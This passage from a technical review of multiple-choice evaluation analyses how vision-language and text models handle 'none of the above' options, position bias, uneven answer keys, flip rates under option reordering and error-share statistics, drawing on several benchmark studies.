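| *z*(*H*) | −0.65 | −0.32 |
| *z*(*F*) | −1.62 | −1.22 |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Criterion, *c* | 1.14 | 0.77 |

The threshold fell considerably, but sensitivity did not improve. If the prompt had only moved the threshold, the hit rate would have been about 40% at a false-NOTA rate of 11.15%. The actual hit rate was slightly lower.

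Tong and colleagues calculate both quantities for each model and then average the results. Their figures differ because *z* is nonlinear, but the conclusion is the same. Average sensitivity fell from 1.15 to 1.02 and the average criterion from 1.27 to 0.86. Their main summary measure, the humility score, still rose from 60.3% to 63.1%. It averages the hit rate with the share of concrete-key items on which the model does not choose NOTA, so it can rise when only the threshold changes.

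The pattern is clear in Gemma-3, whose hit rate rose from 20% to 50% and false-NOTA rate from 3% to 16%, while its sensitivity barely changed, from 1.06 to 1.00. DeepSeek-VL2 and Molmo-D lost the most sensitivity. Both had also lost more than 20 points of accuracy when the options were shuffled, so any change to the input may hurt their performance. Ovis-2 was the main exception in the other direction, with a higher hit rate and a lower false-NOTA rate, perhaps because the instruction weakened its preference for the last option.

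The same calculation changes how some models compare under the standard prompt. Tong and colleagues note that Qwen3-VL-235B's hit rate of 34.6% is hardly better than the 32.3% of the much smaller and older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But the larger model's false-NOTA rate is half as high. Its sensitivity is about 1.76, compared with 1.39 for the smaller model and 1.72 for both Gemini models. Qwen3-VL-235B is therefore about as good as the Gemini models at distinguishing the two kinds of item, and it misses more NOTA answers than they do because its threshold for choosing NOTA is higher.

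### How people compare

Five people each answered 50 unaltered HumbleBench questions, eight of which had NOTA as the correct answer. On average, they chose NOTA on 67.5% of the questions where it was correct, compared with 52.5% for Gemini 3 Flash, the best model on the same questions. Tong and colleagues conclude that people reject unsupported options considerably more reliably than any of the models.

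This conclusion is too strong for the best models. People also had a higher false-NOTA rate, 7.6% against 3.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, and the formula gives a sensitivity of about 1.9 for both when applied to these averages. People seem to have been more willing to choose NOTA, but no better at recognising when it was correct. They have a much larger advantage over the average open model, whose rates on these items give a sensitivity of only 0.6. All of these estimates are rough because each person saw so few items where NOTA was correct.

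Each person also answered 50 items in which the researchers had replaced the correct option with a wrong one. People chose "none of the above" (NOTA) on 62% of these items. The open models, which saw the same questions with the correct option removed, chose it on 24% on average. GLM-4.1V-Thinking came close to the human rate, at 61%. Because NOTA is the correct answer to every one of these items, the scores cannot show whether a higher scorer is better at detecting that the correct option is missing or just more willing to choose NOTA.

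On the unaltered items, the people chose the official answer 68% of the time when it was a concrete option, less often than the strongest models did. Some of the official answers may be debatable. All five people answered 25 of the unaltered items. The majority agreed with the official answer on 21 of these and disagreed with it on one, and there was no majority on the other three.

### Whether the prompt mentions a missing answer

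When a question has no "none of the above" option and no hint that the answer may be missing, models almost never object to a list of wrong options. In *When No Answer Is Correct*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed the correct option from the questions in two video tests, Video-MME and EgoSchema. They gave the Video-MME questions to 11 models. When simply asked to choose an option, none of the models pointed out the missing answer on more than 2.4% of the questions.

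Adding "none of the above" to the answer options helped, but the models still chose it on only 7.9% to 40.9% of the Video-MME items (33.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash), although they had answered 52% to 69% of the original questions correctly. On EgoSchema, eight models chose it on 3.2% to 40.6% of the items.

In another version, the list had no NOTA option, but the instructions allowed the model to reply "none". With this change, Qwen2.5-Omni's detection rate rose from 19.9% to 61.7%, while MiMo-VL's fell from 40.9% to 8.8%. How often a model chooses NOTA may therefore not predict how often it rejects a list in its own words.

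Most of the open models did even worse on temporal reasoning. On those questions in Video-MME, InternVL3 chose NOTA 2.8% of the time and Qwen3-VL 2.3%. Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect that the wrong options in these questions often describe neighbouring events, which makes them unusually plausible. They also found that showing the models more frames from each video raised accuracy on the original questions but made the models less likely to choose NOTA when the correct answer was missing. Their explanation is that richer input helps a model match options to the video but suppresses critical evaluation of the list. The extra frames may also show more of the events that the wrong options mention, which would raise those options' scores.

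Asking the models to reason step by step about each option raised the share of "none of the above" (NOTA) answers from 17.4% to 48.2% for Qwen3-VL and from 13.6% to 25.7% for InternVL3.5. The models may have become better at recognizing when no listed option was correct, more willing to choose NOTA in general, or both. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't report how often the models chose NOTA when a listed option was correct.

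Miyai and colleagues also tested image models on ordinary questions, where better detection of missing answers came with lower accuracy. When LLaVA-NeXT-13B reasoned step by step, it detected 60.5% of missing answers instead of 23.2%, but its accuracy on the ordinary versions fell from 72.6% to 60.0%. When GPT-4o had to reconsider its answers, its detection rate rose from 52.3% to 75.1%, but its ordinary accuracy fell from 80.2% to 69.8%. The prompts were still useful overall, because both models more often answered both the ordinary and the unanswerable version of a question correctly.

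The best way to tell a model that the correct answer may be missing varies between models. Miyai and colleagues compared listing "none of the above" (NOTA) as an option with instructing the model to answer "none of the above" if all the options were wrong. CogVLM-17B solved 39.3% of the pairs with the listed option and 3.8% with the instruction, while LLaVA-NeXT-34B did better with the instruction (55.1%) than with the listed option (29.9%). The prompt with the listed option also told the model to answer directly with a letter, so these results don't isolate the effect of how NOTA was mentioned.

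*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* removed the correct option from mathematics questions and told text models that they would lose points for choosing a wrong option but not for answering "ABSTAIN". Raising the penalty from half a point to two points made almost no difference, but telling the models outright that there might be no valid option made them choose wrong options much less often. On questions that it had reliably solved with the correct option present, Gemini 3 Flash chose a wrong option 31% of the time when the prompt mentioned only the penalty, 33% when the prompt also invited it to abstain if unsure, and 9% when the prompt told it to abstain if no option was valid.

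Even with that instruction, GPT-5 chose a wrong option on 12% of all the mathematics items, GPT-5-mini on 14%, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 21%. On a smaller set covering many subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on 47% of the items.

The wording of a "none of the above" option also affects how often models choose it. In experiments by Tam and colleagues, when this option was the correct answer, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose it 32% of the time when it was worded "None of the above" but only 13% when it was worded "Answer not found". For GPT-4o mini, the rates were 48% and 38%. Comparisons between tests that word this option differently therefore need some care.

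### Models that hedge too often

Some models choose "none of the above" (NOTA) when the correct answer is in the list. The clearest multimodal example is in *Visual Reasoning Evaluation of Grok, Deepseek's Janus, Gemini, Qwen, Mistral, and ChatGPT* (Jegham, Abdelatti and Hendawi, 2025), which tested nine models on 120 multi-image questions. The correct answer to 40 of these was "None of the choices provided". The table shows how many times six of the models wrongly chose NOTA, calculated from the published totals.

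| Model | Hedge chosen when it was the key | Hedge chosen when a concrete option was the key |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-o1 | 28 of 40 | 4 of 80 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20 of 40 | 6 of 80 |
| GPT-4o | 18 of 40 | 7 of 80 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 21 of 40 | 12 of 80 |
| QVQ-72B | 34 of 40 | 17 of 80 |
| Grok 3 | 21 of 40 | 24 of 80 |

Grok 3 chose "none of the above" 45 times, and 24 of those answers were wrong. Jegham and colleagues describe it as overly conservative, but it also missed 19 of the 40 items on which that option was correct. Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose the option correctly just as often and wrongly half as often, so Grok 3's problem was at least partly that it was poor at telling when the option was correct. QVQ-72B is a better example of a model that chooses the option readily, since it did so correctly on 34 of the 40 items and wrongly on 17 others.

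A position preference is unlikely to explain the result for Grok 3. Its answers were the third most consistent among the nine models when Jegham and colleagues reordered the options. But the test was small and used a beta version through the public website. On HumbleBench, the later Grok 4.3 has a false-NOTA rate of 2.8%. The two rates are not directly comparable because the questions differ, but there is little reason to think heavy hedging is a lasting trait of Grok models.

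Adding an "Unknown" option can greatly reduce text models' accuracy on some kinds of question. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" to logic questions whose correct answer was always "True" or "False". Three models, including GPT-5.4-nano, then chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. When "Unknown" was added to ordinary four-option questions, it was chosen on at most 7.4% of the items in any test.

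The wording of the added option hardly mattered in this case. "I don't know" and even unrelated words such as "Cerulean" had much the same effect as "Unknown". One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for its uncertainty. Moving "Unknown" to another place in the list changed the rate by at most 4.1 points. Adding a third option was enough to produce the effect, at least for logic questions, where "cannot be determined" is often a legitimate answer.

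Ling and colleagues then removed the option and repeated the questions on which the models had chosen it. The models got about 66% right, which the researchers take as evidence that the models could have answered the first time. But guessing between "True" and "False" gives 50%, so a model that knew about a third of the answers and guessed the rest would also score about 66%. The extra option seems to make models withhold some answers they could give, but much of the hedging may reflect real uncertainty.

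### Which error is more common

With neutral prompts, multimodal models are much more likely to underuse "none of the above" (NOTA) than to overuse it. On HumbleBench, 24 of the 27 models chose NOTA less often than it was correct. The exceptions were Cambrian-8B; Ovis-2, which favors the last option; and Insight-V, which answered only a third of all items correctly. The video results show the same pattern. Even when noise replaced the HumbleBench photographs, the open models chose an answer other than NOTA almost half the time.

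The newer and larger models on HumbleBench are generally better at recognising when "none of the above" (NOTA) is correct, but most still need strong evidence before they choose it. A cautious prompt can make some models choose it too often instead. With that prompt, 7 of the 20 open models chose NOTA more often than it was correct, compared with 3 under the standard prompt. Among the other multimodal models, only Grok 3 and QVQ-72B have so far clearly overused NOTA under a neutral prompt, both in a test of 120 questions.

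## How a default choice changes the accuracy score

A model that falls back on the first option, on the letter "D" or on "none of the above" can gain or lose points compared with guessing evenly, or score the same. The effect depends mainly on how often the default option is the correct answer.

### Knowledge plus guesses

Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the items and guesses on the rest. Let *g*ⱼ be the share of items whose key is at position *j*, and *d*ⱼ the share of the model's guesses that go to position *j*. A guess at position *j* is right with probability *g*ⱼ, so adding up the positions gives the success rate of all the guesses:

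accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) × (*g*₁*d*₁ + *g*₂*d*₂ + … + *g*ₙ*d*ₙ)

The formula also works for letters, or for a hedge whose position varies, if *j* stands for the letter or the hedge instead of the position.

The table applies it to a model that knows 40% of the answers on a four-option test. The second column is for a test with balanced keys, and the third is for a test where A is the key on 40% of the items and each other position is the key on 20%.

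| What the model does when it does not know | Balanced keys | 40% of keys at A |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 55% | 64% |
| Always picks D | 55% | 52% |
| Picks each position equally often | 55% | 55% |
| Picks A 40% of the time and each other position 20% | 55% | 57% |

Consider a model that knows 40% of the answers and picks the same default letter for the rest. If the correct answers are spread evenly across the four letters, the model scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55% whatever its default. If 40% of the correct answers are A and each other letter has 20%, it scores 64% when its default is A and 52% when its default is any other letter.

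A guesser with no preference scores 55% on either test. A little algebra shows why:

*g*₁*d*₁ + … + *g*ₙ*d*ₙ = 1/*n* + (*g*₁ − 1/*n*)(*d*₁ − 1/*n*) + … + (*g*ₙ − 1/*n*)(*d*ₙ − 1/*n*)

If either the keys or the guesses are spread evenly across the positions, every product on the right is zero and only the chance rate of 1/*n* remains. A default option therefore changes the score only when the keys are also uneven. It raises the score if the guesses and the keys are concentrated in the same positions, and lowers it if they are concentrated in different ones.

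### Two ways the formula can fail

The formula assumes that whether a model knows an item is independent of the key's position, so the items it doesn't know have the same mix of keys as the whole test. Suppose instead that 40% of the items have their key at A and the model knows exactly those items. Guessing A on the rest adds nothing, so the model scores 40%. If it knows the same number of items but all of them have their keys elsewhere, guessing A on the rest raises its score to 80%. Real tests are unlikely to be so extreme, but when a test combines several sources, one source may well have both easier items and a different mix of key positions.

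The formula also makes a bigger simplification by treating every item as either known or a pure guess. In the earlier additive-model example, the first-position bonus made the model miss the hard item in two of four rotations, when it would otherwise have been right in all four. On a test with equal numbers of clear, hard and unreadable items and perfectly balanced keys, the bonus would lower accuracy from 75% to 58%.

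A position preference can also raise accuracy. If the model rates a distractor slightly above the key, it is always wrong without the preference, but with it the model is right whenever the key comes first. When keys are balanced across positions, the preference therefore moves accuracy on doubtful items towards the chance rate. This lowers the overall score if the model leans towards the right answer more often than towards a wrong one, as should usually be true of a model that has learned anything about the subject.

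### Where uneven keys come from

Test makers who use a model to write questions may get an answer key that favors some positions without noticing. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had ten language models write four-option questions about school subjects and news articles, and five vision-language models write questions about pictures. Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A on the school-subject and picture questions, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to put it at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Almost all the models put too few correct answers at D.

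The published deviation for Gemini 3 Pro implies that B or C was the correct answer to about 83% of the school-subject questions. On a test with this distribution, a model that knew 40% of the answers would score about 65% if it split its guesses on the other questions evenly between B and C, but about 45% if it split them evenly between A and D.

The position of the correct answer seems to be partly settled before the model writes any options. Tang and colleagues could predict the position better than chance from a model's internal state while it was writing the question. They then altered that state in Llama-3.2-3B by adding a vector that pointed from "correct answer at A" towards "correct answer at B". This moved up to 22% of the correct answers from A to B, while random vectors of the same size moved 8% to 10%. The change sometimes altered the question too, so the position can't be freely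 adjusted on its own.

Asking the models to balance the answer keys helped, especially with reasoning models, but smaller models still did poorly. Having a program shuffle the options after the model writes them is simpler and safer.

### When hedging pays

The formula also shows when a model gains by falling back on NOTA. Let *h* be the share of items on which NOTA is the key, in a list of *n* options that includes NOTA. If the other keys are evenly spread, a guess at NOTA is right with probability *h*, and a guess at a concrete option with probability (1 − *h*)/(*n* − 1). NOTA is the better guess if

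*h* > (1 − *h*)/(*n* − 1), which simplifies to *h* > 1/*n*.

The break-even rate is therefore 25% with four options and 20% with five. The table shows how a default choice changes the score of a model that knows 40% of the answers on a four-option test.

| Share of items with NOTA as the key | Always guesses NOTA | Guesses among the concrete options |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 60% |
| 10% | 46% | 58% |
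| 25% | 55% | 55% |
| 40% | 64% | 52% |
| 100% | 100% | 40% |

NOTA is the correct answer on 14.57% of HumbleBench's five-option items, which is below the break-even rate. A blind guess on HumbleBench is right 14.6% of the time if it is NOTA and 21.4% of the time if it is a concrete option. On the 120-question test where Grok 3 overused NOTA, NOTA was the correct answer on a third of the items, which is above the break-even rate for a test with four or more options. The same cautious behaviour can therefore lower a model's score on one test and raise it on another.

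The effect of defaulting to NOTA on accuracy depends on the share of NOTA keys among the items on which the model is guessing. This share can be higher than in the whole test, because most models are worse at rejecting a complete list than at recognising a correct option. Ruling out one distractor makes every remaining answer more likely in the same proportion, so it does not change whether NOTA is a better guess than a remaining option. But if the model has evidence favouring one concrete option, it should choose NOTA only when NOTA is more likely than that option.

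### Accuracy by key position

A balanced key protects the average score from a default option, but the default still decides which items the model gets right. At position *j*, the formula gives

accuracy at position *j* = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *d*ⱼ

In the example with *k* = 40%, a model that always guesses A answers all the items keyed A correctly and 40% of the others. Its average is 55%, the same as a model that scores 55% at every position.

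Pandya, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *NTSEBENCH*, measured how accuracy changed with the position of the correct answer on puzzles from an Indian school talent examination. They put every correct answer first, then second, third and fourth, and ran each version three times. They also ran a version with the correct answers in random positions. The table shows two models' results on the puzzles with images, and on one category of these, in which the model has to complete an unfinished figure.

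| Items and model | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All image puzzles, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.2% | 37.8% | 37.7% | 32.9% | 37.6% |
| All image puzzles, GPT-4o | 31.8% | 37.2% | 36.1% | 33.8% | 32.9% |
| Incomplete figures, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.3% | 26.2% | 24.8% | 15.3% | 30.5% |
| Incomplete figures, GPT-4o | 12.4% | 29.1% | 27.3% | 30.1% | 25.5% |

Averaged over all the image puzzles, Gemini's four position scores come to 37.9%, almost exactly its score with random positions. The formula predicts this, because random placement makes the keys roughly even. It also gives a rough estimate of Gemini's guesses: about 31% at the first position, 25% at each of the next two and 19% at the last. (This treats all the items as having four options, though about a tenth of the test has five.)

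The preference is much stronger on the 94 incomplete figures. Gemini scored 54% with the correct answers first and 15% with them last, while GPT-4o scored 12% with them first and 30% with them last. The placement of the correct answers therefore determines which model looks far better at this task. With the correct answers in random positions, the two models scored five points apart and close to chance.

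Gemini's preference for the first position did not extend to clock puzzles, where its accuracy was lowest when the correct answer came first (57%) and highest when it came third (69%). Opposite preferences in different categories partly cancel out in the average, so even accuracy broken down by the correct answer's position can hide a strong preference if the evaluator calculates it only for the whole test.

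Gemini also scored about five points higher with the original order of the options than with random positions, on both text and image puzzles. Pandya and colleagues suspect that it had memorised some of the answers. An uneven spread of correct answers across positions in the original papers cannot fully explain the difference. On the text puzzles about coding and decoding words, Gemini scored 61% with the original order, but no more than 52% when the correct answer was always in the same position, whichever position was used. If only the mix of positions mattered, the original score would be an average of the four single-position scores, so it could not exceed the highest of them.

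### Small subsets

Correct answers can be spread evenly across the options in a whole test but unevenly in parts of it. In the 70 easy aircraft questions by Atabuzzaman and colleagues, for example, the correct answer is A for 21 questions and D for 11. A model that knew 40% of these answers would score 58% if it guessed A on the rest and 49% if it guessed D.

Chance alone produces differences of this size. If a program places the keys of a four-option test at random, the share at A has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points in a set of 70 items and 9 points in a set of 23, the size of the smallest category in *NTSEBENCH*. If a model guesses on 60% of the items and always picks A, a 9-point difference in the share of keys at A changes its score by more than 5 points. Small categories therefore need balanced keys or several runs with different option orders.

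Changing a few answers can also change the score considerably. When the system described by Chauhan checked its 50 answers with reordered options, it changed four of them, all from wrong to right, and its score rose from 84% to 92%. The number of "D" answers fell only from 22 to 20, so the improvement was hard to see from the letter counts.

### Worst-case reorderings

A stricter test counts an item as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every order of the options. In *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*, Zong, Yu and colleagues (2024) scored 13 vision-language models this way on four image tests. LLaVA-v1.5-13B's accuracy fell from 83% to 47% on A-OKVQA and from 62% to 19% on SEED-Bench. The most robust model on A-OKVQA, Emu2-Chat, fell from 82% to 64%.

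In about half of the combinations of model and test, the worst-case score was below the chance rate for a single order. Such a score can still be better than guessing. With four options, a model that guessed afresh each time would be right 25% of the time in a single order but almost never in all 24 orders, so its worst-case score would be close to zero.

The results still show that dividing items into known answers and pure guesses is too simple. Under that division, LLaVA-v1.5-13B's ordinary score of 83% with balanced keys implies that about 78% of its answers were known. It should have got all of those right in every order, but its worst-case score was only 47%. For many items, the model must have favoured the right answer, but not strongly enough to choose it in every order.

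Zong and colleagues argue that position bias cannot explain losses of this size. On text-only MMLU questions, Llama2-7B scored between 31% and 60% when all the correct answers were at one position, depending on the position. These scores were all above chance, but its worst-case score was 6%.

This comparison does not rule out a fixed position preference, because the hard item in the additive model shows the same pattern. When its key is not first, the weakest distractor is first in a third of the orders, and the model still answers those correctly. Accuracy is therefore above 25% at every key position, but the item fails the worst-case test. But the researchers are right that the arrangement of the distractors matters as well as the position of the key.

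An experiment with Llama2-7B gives better evidence that the preference is not simply fixed. Estimating the model's general preference for each letter and removing it from the answers raised the worst-case score only from 6.2% to 6.4%. If a constant preference had caused most of the failures, this correction should have raised the score much more.

### Flip rate

The *flip rate* is the share of items on which a model's chosen content changes at least once when an evaluator tries several orders of the options. It includes items that the model gets wrong, whereas the worst-case score counts only correct answers.

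A model can have a high flip rate even if its accuracy stays the same when the options are rotated. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers on a four-option test and always guesses the first option on the rest. Each rotation changes its answer on the other 60% of the items. If the correct answers to those items are spread evenly across the four positions, the model still scores 55% in every rotation, because it gains as many correct guesses as it loses. Some flips also go from one wrong answer to another, which doesn't affect the score.

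The flip rate grows with the number of orders tried, since each new order is another chance for the answer to change. Suppose a model chooses the same content in 90% of orders and a different option in the other 10%. If each order is an independent draw, an evaluator sees the answer change in 18% of cases with two orders, 47% with six and 65% with ten.

In *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how the flip rate on video questions grows as more option orders are tried. They tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from each of three tests, with the options in ten different orders. The average flip rate was 25.3% with two orders, 36.4% with three, 48.8% with six and 54.0% with ten. Going from eight orders to ten added only two points, so ten orders seem to catch most of the changes.

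Testing only the original and reversed option orders misses many answer changes. On the items that allowed an exact reversal, testing these two orders found changes in 32% of cases, compared with 58% for ten orders. Flip rates from two studies are comparable only if both used the same number of orders.

### The same-order control

Not every flip is due to the new order. Some systems choose their words partly at random, and even a system set to take the most probable word each time can vary slightly because of how the hardware carries out the calculations. To measure this, Paruchuri and colleagues gave a model the same order six times and calculated the flip rate for these identical prompts. They then subtracted it from the flip rate for six different orders:

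excess due to order = flip rate with different orders − flip rate with the same order

Both rates must come from the same number of runs, because random changes also accumulate over repeated runs. The difference between the rates is an estimate for the whole set of items and does not show which individual flips were random.

For the two Gemini models tested on MMLU-Pro, a text-only test, option order accounted for about 51% to 75% of the flip rate. The remaining flips, up to about half of the total, could have been random, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. When randomness was increased, the excess on multiple-choice questions shrank from about 5 points to about 2.

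Random variation matters much less in the video study. Zhu and colleagues reran InternVL2.5-8B with the same frames and option orders, and all 5,930 answers matched the first run. Its flip rates of 52% to 62% must therefore come from the order of the options. When the two Qwen models were rerun, their most common answer across the ten option orders changed on 2.3% and 3.7% of the questions.

### Flip rates for text, image and video questions

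The table gives the flip rates for reordered options for all the models that Paruchuri and colleagues tested in May 2026.

| Models | Flip rate over six orders |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5.5: 9%; 5.4-mini: 23% |
| Gemini | 3.1 Pro: 11%; 3 Flash: 17% |
| Claude | Opus 4.7: 13%; Sonnet 4.6: 20% |
| Qwen3.5-VL | 0.8B: 79%; 2B: 67%; 4B: 46%; 9B: 40%; 27B: 27% |
| InternVL3.5 | 4B: 45%; 8B: 44%; 14B: 40%; 38B: 29% |
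| Kimi-VL-A3B | 45% |
| MedGemma | 4B: 57%; 27B: 43% |
| Average of all 18 | 36% |

All the models accept images, but these rates come from two text-only tests, MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA. They show how the models handle lists of options in text questions, but not in questions whose answer depends on a picture.

When the options were reordered on MathVision, a test of mathematics problems with pictures, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer on 29% of the items and Gemini 3 Flash on 35%. These rates are two to three times higher than on the text tests. The pictures may be partly responsible, but the problems may also be harder. Paruchuri and colleagues report same-order results only for MMLU-Pro, so it is unclear how many of the MathVision changes were random rather than caused by the new order.

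More capable models generally flipped less often. The rank correlation between ability and flip rate was about −0.95 across all the kinds of reordering in the study, which also included reordering documents and images. Part of this correlation arises because the researchers estimated ability from the same answers they used to calculate flip rates. Size alone did not determine the flip rate, since the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma flipped more often than the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-VL.

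Zhu and colleagues used three tests, all consisting of video questions. The table gives each model's flip rate on each test, followed by the difference in accuracy between the best and worst of the ten orders.

| Model | EgoSchema | MVBench | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.8%; 5.8 points | 66.4%; 4.6 points | 47.8%; 2.6 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.8%; 3.2 points | 58.2%; 4.0 points | 51.8%; 3.8 points |
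| InternVL2.5-8B | 61.6%; 5.4 points | 54.8%; 4.0 points | 51.6%; 2.2 points |

The models changed their answers on 41% to 66% of the questions, but their scores moved by at most 5.8 points. InternVL2.5 had the steadiest score on Video-MME, even though it changed its answer on more than half of the questions. Of the answers that were correct in one order, 39% were wrong in at least one of the other nine orders.

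An item counts as a flip if the answer changes in just one of ten orders, so these flip rates do not mean that the models were choosing at random. On average, the two Qwen models gave their most common answer in about 81% of the orders and their most common letter in only 46%. They mostly followed the content of the options, but their choice sometimes changed with the order.

Some questions are also more prone to flips than others. When two models saw the same questions in the same orders, both flipped on more questions than we would expect if their flips were unrelated. Still, only one model flipped on about 30% to 38% of the questions, so the questions alone do not determine the result.

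### When rankings change

A difference of a few points matters little to a model's own score but can change which of two similar models ranks first. On both MVBench and Video-MME, nine of the ten orders in the video study gave the same ranking of InternVL2.5 and Qwen3-VL, and one reversed it. An evaluator who used only that order would have had no sign that the others gave the opposite ranking.

The choice of video frames has a similar effect. Evaluators usually show a model a fixed number of evenly spaced frames, but they can start at slightly different moments in the video. When Zhu and colleagues shifted the start, the most common answer over ten orders changed on 19% of the questions for Qwen3-VL and 20% for Qwen2.5-VL, though accuracy moved by less than two points. Qwen3-VL's lead over Qwen2.5-VL was 4.0, 6.1 or 6.7 points, depending on where the frames started.

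Changing the layout can also reverse a ranking, especially when the lead is small. Rosenthal and colleagues compared small and large versions of the same models on V\*Bench, an image test. The larger Qwen2.5-VL led by about 3 points on average, but the smaller one scored higher in 7 of the 48 layouts. The larger Gemma-3 led by about 11 points and scored higher in all 48. A lead of two or three points may therefore depend on how the evaluator set up the test.

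Many rankings stay the same when the options are reordered. In *VMMU* (2025), a test of multimodal models in Vietnamese, shuffling the options changed accuracy by only 0.33 points and did not change the ranking. This supports the claim that option order does not explain the differences between those models. The models' individual answers may still have changed, as in the video study, where about half of the answers changed while the scores stayed fairly steady.

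A ranking can be reliable even when models' answers are unstable. When Paruchuri and colleagues kept only the items that a model answered the same way in all six orders, the six commercial models ranked the same as on the full set.

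## Measuring bias from the wrong answers

Measuring a flip rate takes several runs with the options in different orders, but a single ordinary run also contains some evidence of a default option. A model that defaults to "A" when uncertain will answer "A" to many items whose correct answer is B, C or D, so an evaluator can look for the default by counting how often each letter appears among the model's wrong answers.

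### From raw answers to error shares

The first step is to build a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each correct letter and one column for each chosen letter. The example below uses one of the imaginary models from the previous section. It answers 40% of the items correctly without guessing. On the rest, it guesses A 40% of the time and each other option 20% of the time. The test has 400 four-option items, with each letter correct on 100 of them, and the table shows the model's expected counts.

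| | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C | Chose D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key at A | 64 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Key at B | 24 | 52 | 12 | 12 |
| Key at C | 24 | 12 | 52 | 12 |
| Key at D | 24 | 12 | 12 | 52 |
| All answers | 136 | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| Wrong answers | 72 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Share of wrong answers | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal. Dropping them leaves 180 errors, and 40% of these are at A, which is exactly the rate at which the model picks A when it guesses. A's share of all 400 answers is only 34%, because the 160 questions that the model answers correctly without guessing are spread evenly over the four letters, which makes the preference look weaker.

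The dilution makes stronger models look less biased. Suppose a second model guesses in the same way but knows 80% of the answers.

| Measure | Knows 40% | Knows 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all answers at A | 34% | 28% |
| Extra accuracy when the key is at A | 12 points | 4 points |
| Share of errors at A | 40% | 40% |

Ok and colleagues prove a similar result for tests that present every item in every order. For any option, the gap between its share of all answers and an even share equals the flip rate multiplied by the same gap on the items that flip. A surplus of 6 points at A can therefore come from a model that flips on 60% of items and has a 10-point preference for A on those items, or from one that flips on 20% and has a 30-point preference on those.

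### What even guessing would produce

An even guesser does not always produce even errors. As before, let *k* be the share of items the model knows, *g*ⱼ the share of keys at option *j*, and *d*ⱼ the share of guesses that go there. On a test of *N* items, the model makes (1 − *k*)*N* guesses. A guess goes to option *j* with probability *d*ⱼ and is wrong with probability 1 − *g*ⱼ, so the average number of errors at *j* is

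(1 − *k*) × *N* × *d*ⱼ × (1 − *g*ⱼ)

Dividing by the total number of errors cancels *k* and *N*:

expected share of errors at *j* = *d*ⱼ(1 − *g*ⱼ) / [*d*₁(1 − *g*₁) + … + *d*ₙ(1 − *g*ₙ)]

If a model guesses evenly, every *d*ⱼ is 1/*n* and the expected share of errors on option *j* is (1 − *g*ⱼ)/(*n* − 1). This share is lower for options that are correct more often, because they have fewer chances to be a wrong answer. On HumbleBench, NOTA is the correct answer on 14.57% of the five-option items, and the other four options are correct roughly equally often. Even guessing would therefore put 21.4% of errors on NOTA and 19.7% on each concrete option.

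The correction is larger when the keys are less evenly distributed. If 40% of the keys are at A and 20% at each other letter, a model that guesses evenly makes 20% of its errors at A. The model in the first table would make 33% of its errors there, which looks like a mild preference compared with 25% but is well above 20%. To recover how often the model guesses each option, an evaluator divides each error share by 1 − *g*ⱼ and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Here, this recovers the model's guessing rates of 40% for A and 20% for each other letter.

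Evaluators need to count how often each letter is the correct answer, or key, because assumptions about the keys can be wrong. Chauhan assumed that the keys were spread almost evenly when concluding that a question-answering system had a bias towards D. After the correction with reordered options, only four of the 50 answers were wrong, but 20 were still D, so D must have been the key at least 16 times. Some of the extra D answers were therefore correct. Keys can also be uneven within one subject. Tang and colleagues found that most of the models they studied tended to put the correct answer at A when writing mathematics questions.

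### NOTA's share of errors on HumbleBench

Tong and colleagues publish the rates needed to calculate NOTA's share of a model's errors. Multiplying the false-NOTA rate by 85.43%, the share of items whose correct answer is a concrete option, gives the share of all items on which the model wrongly chose NOTA. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B this is 2.7%. The model got 27.8% of all items wrong, so NOTA accounts for about 10% of its errors.

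The 21.4% benchmark assumes that the items on which a model guesses have the same mix of keys as the whole test. On HumbleBench they don't, because models miss NOTA keys much more often than concrete ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B makes 35% of its errors on items whose key is NOTA, where choosing NOTA cannot be an error. A fairer comparison keeps the number of errors in each row of the table fixed and spreads them evenly over that row's wrong options. The table shows NOTA's actual share and the share this calculation predicts.

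| Model | NOTA's share of errors | Share if each row's errors were even |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 1.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 5.6% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5 | 9.7% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.8% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 17.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 19.7% | 17.6% |
| Ovis-2 | 31.7% | 17.9% |
| Cambrian-8B | 55.1% | 22.2% |

Cambrian-8B clearly falls back on NOTA, and Llama 3.2 almost never does. (The shares are slightly too low for any model that sometimes gave no valid letter, because Tong and colleagues count such replies as errors.)

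When Gemini 3 Flash misses a question with a concrete key, it chooses NOTA one time in four, about as often as it chooses each of the three distractors. These errors show no reluctance to choose NOTA. But the model misses 48% of the questions where NOTA is the key and only 18% of those with a concrete key. An evaluator who looked only at error shares would not notice this gap, so the miss rate for each type of key matters too.

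### Summary statistics and what they miss

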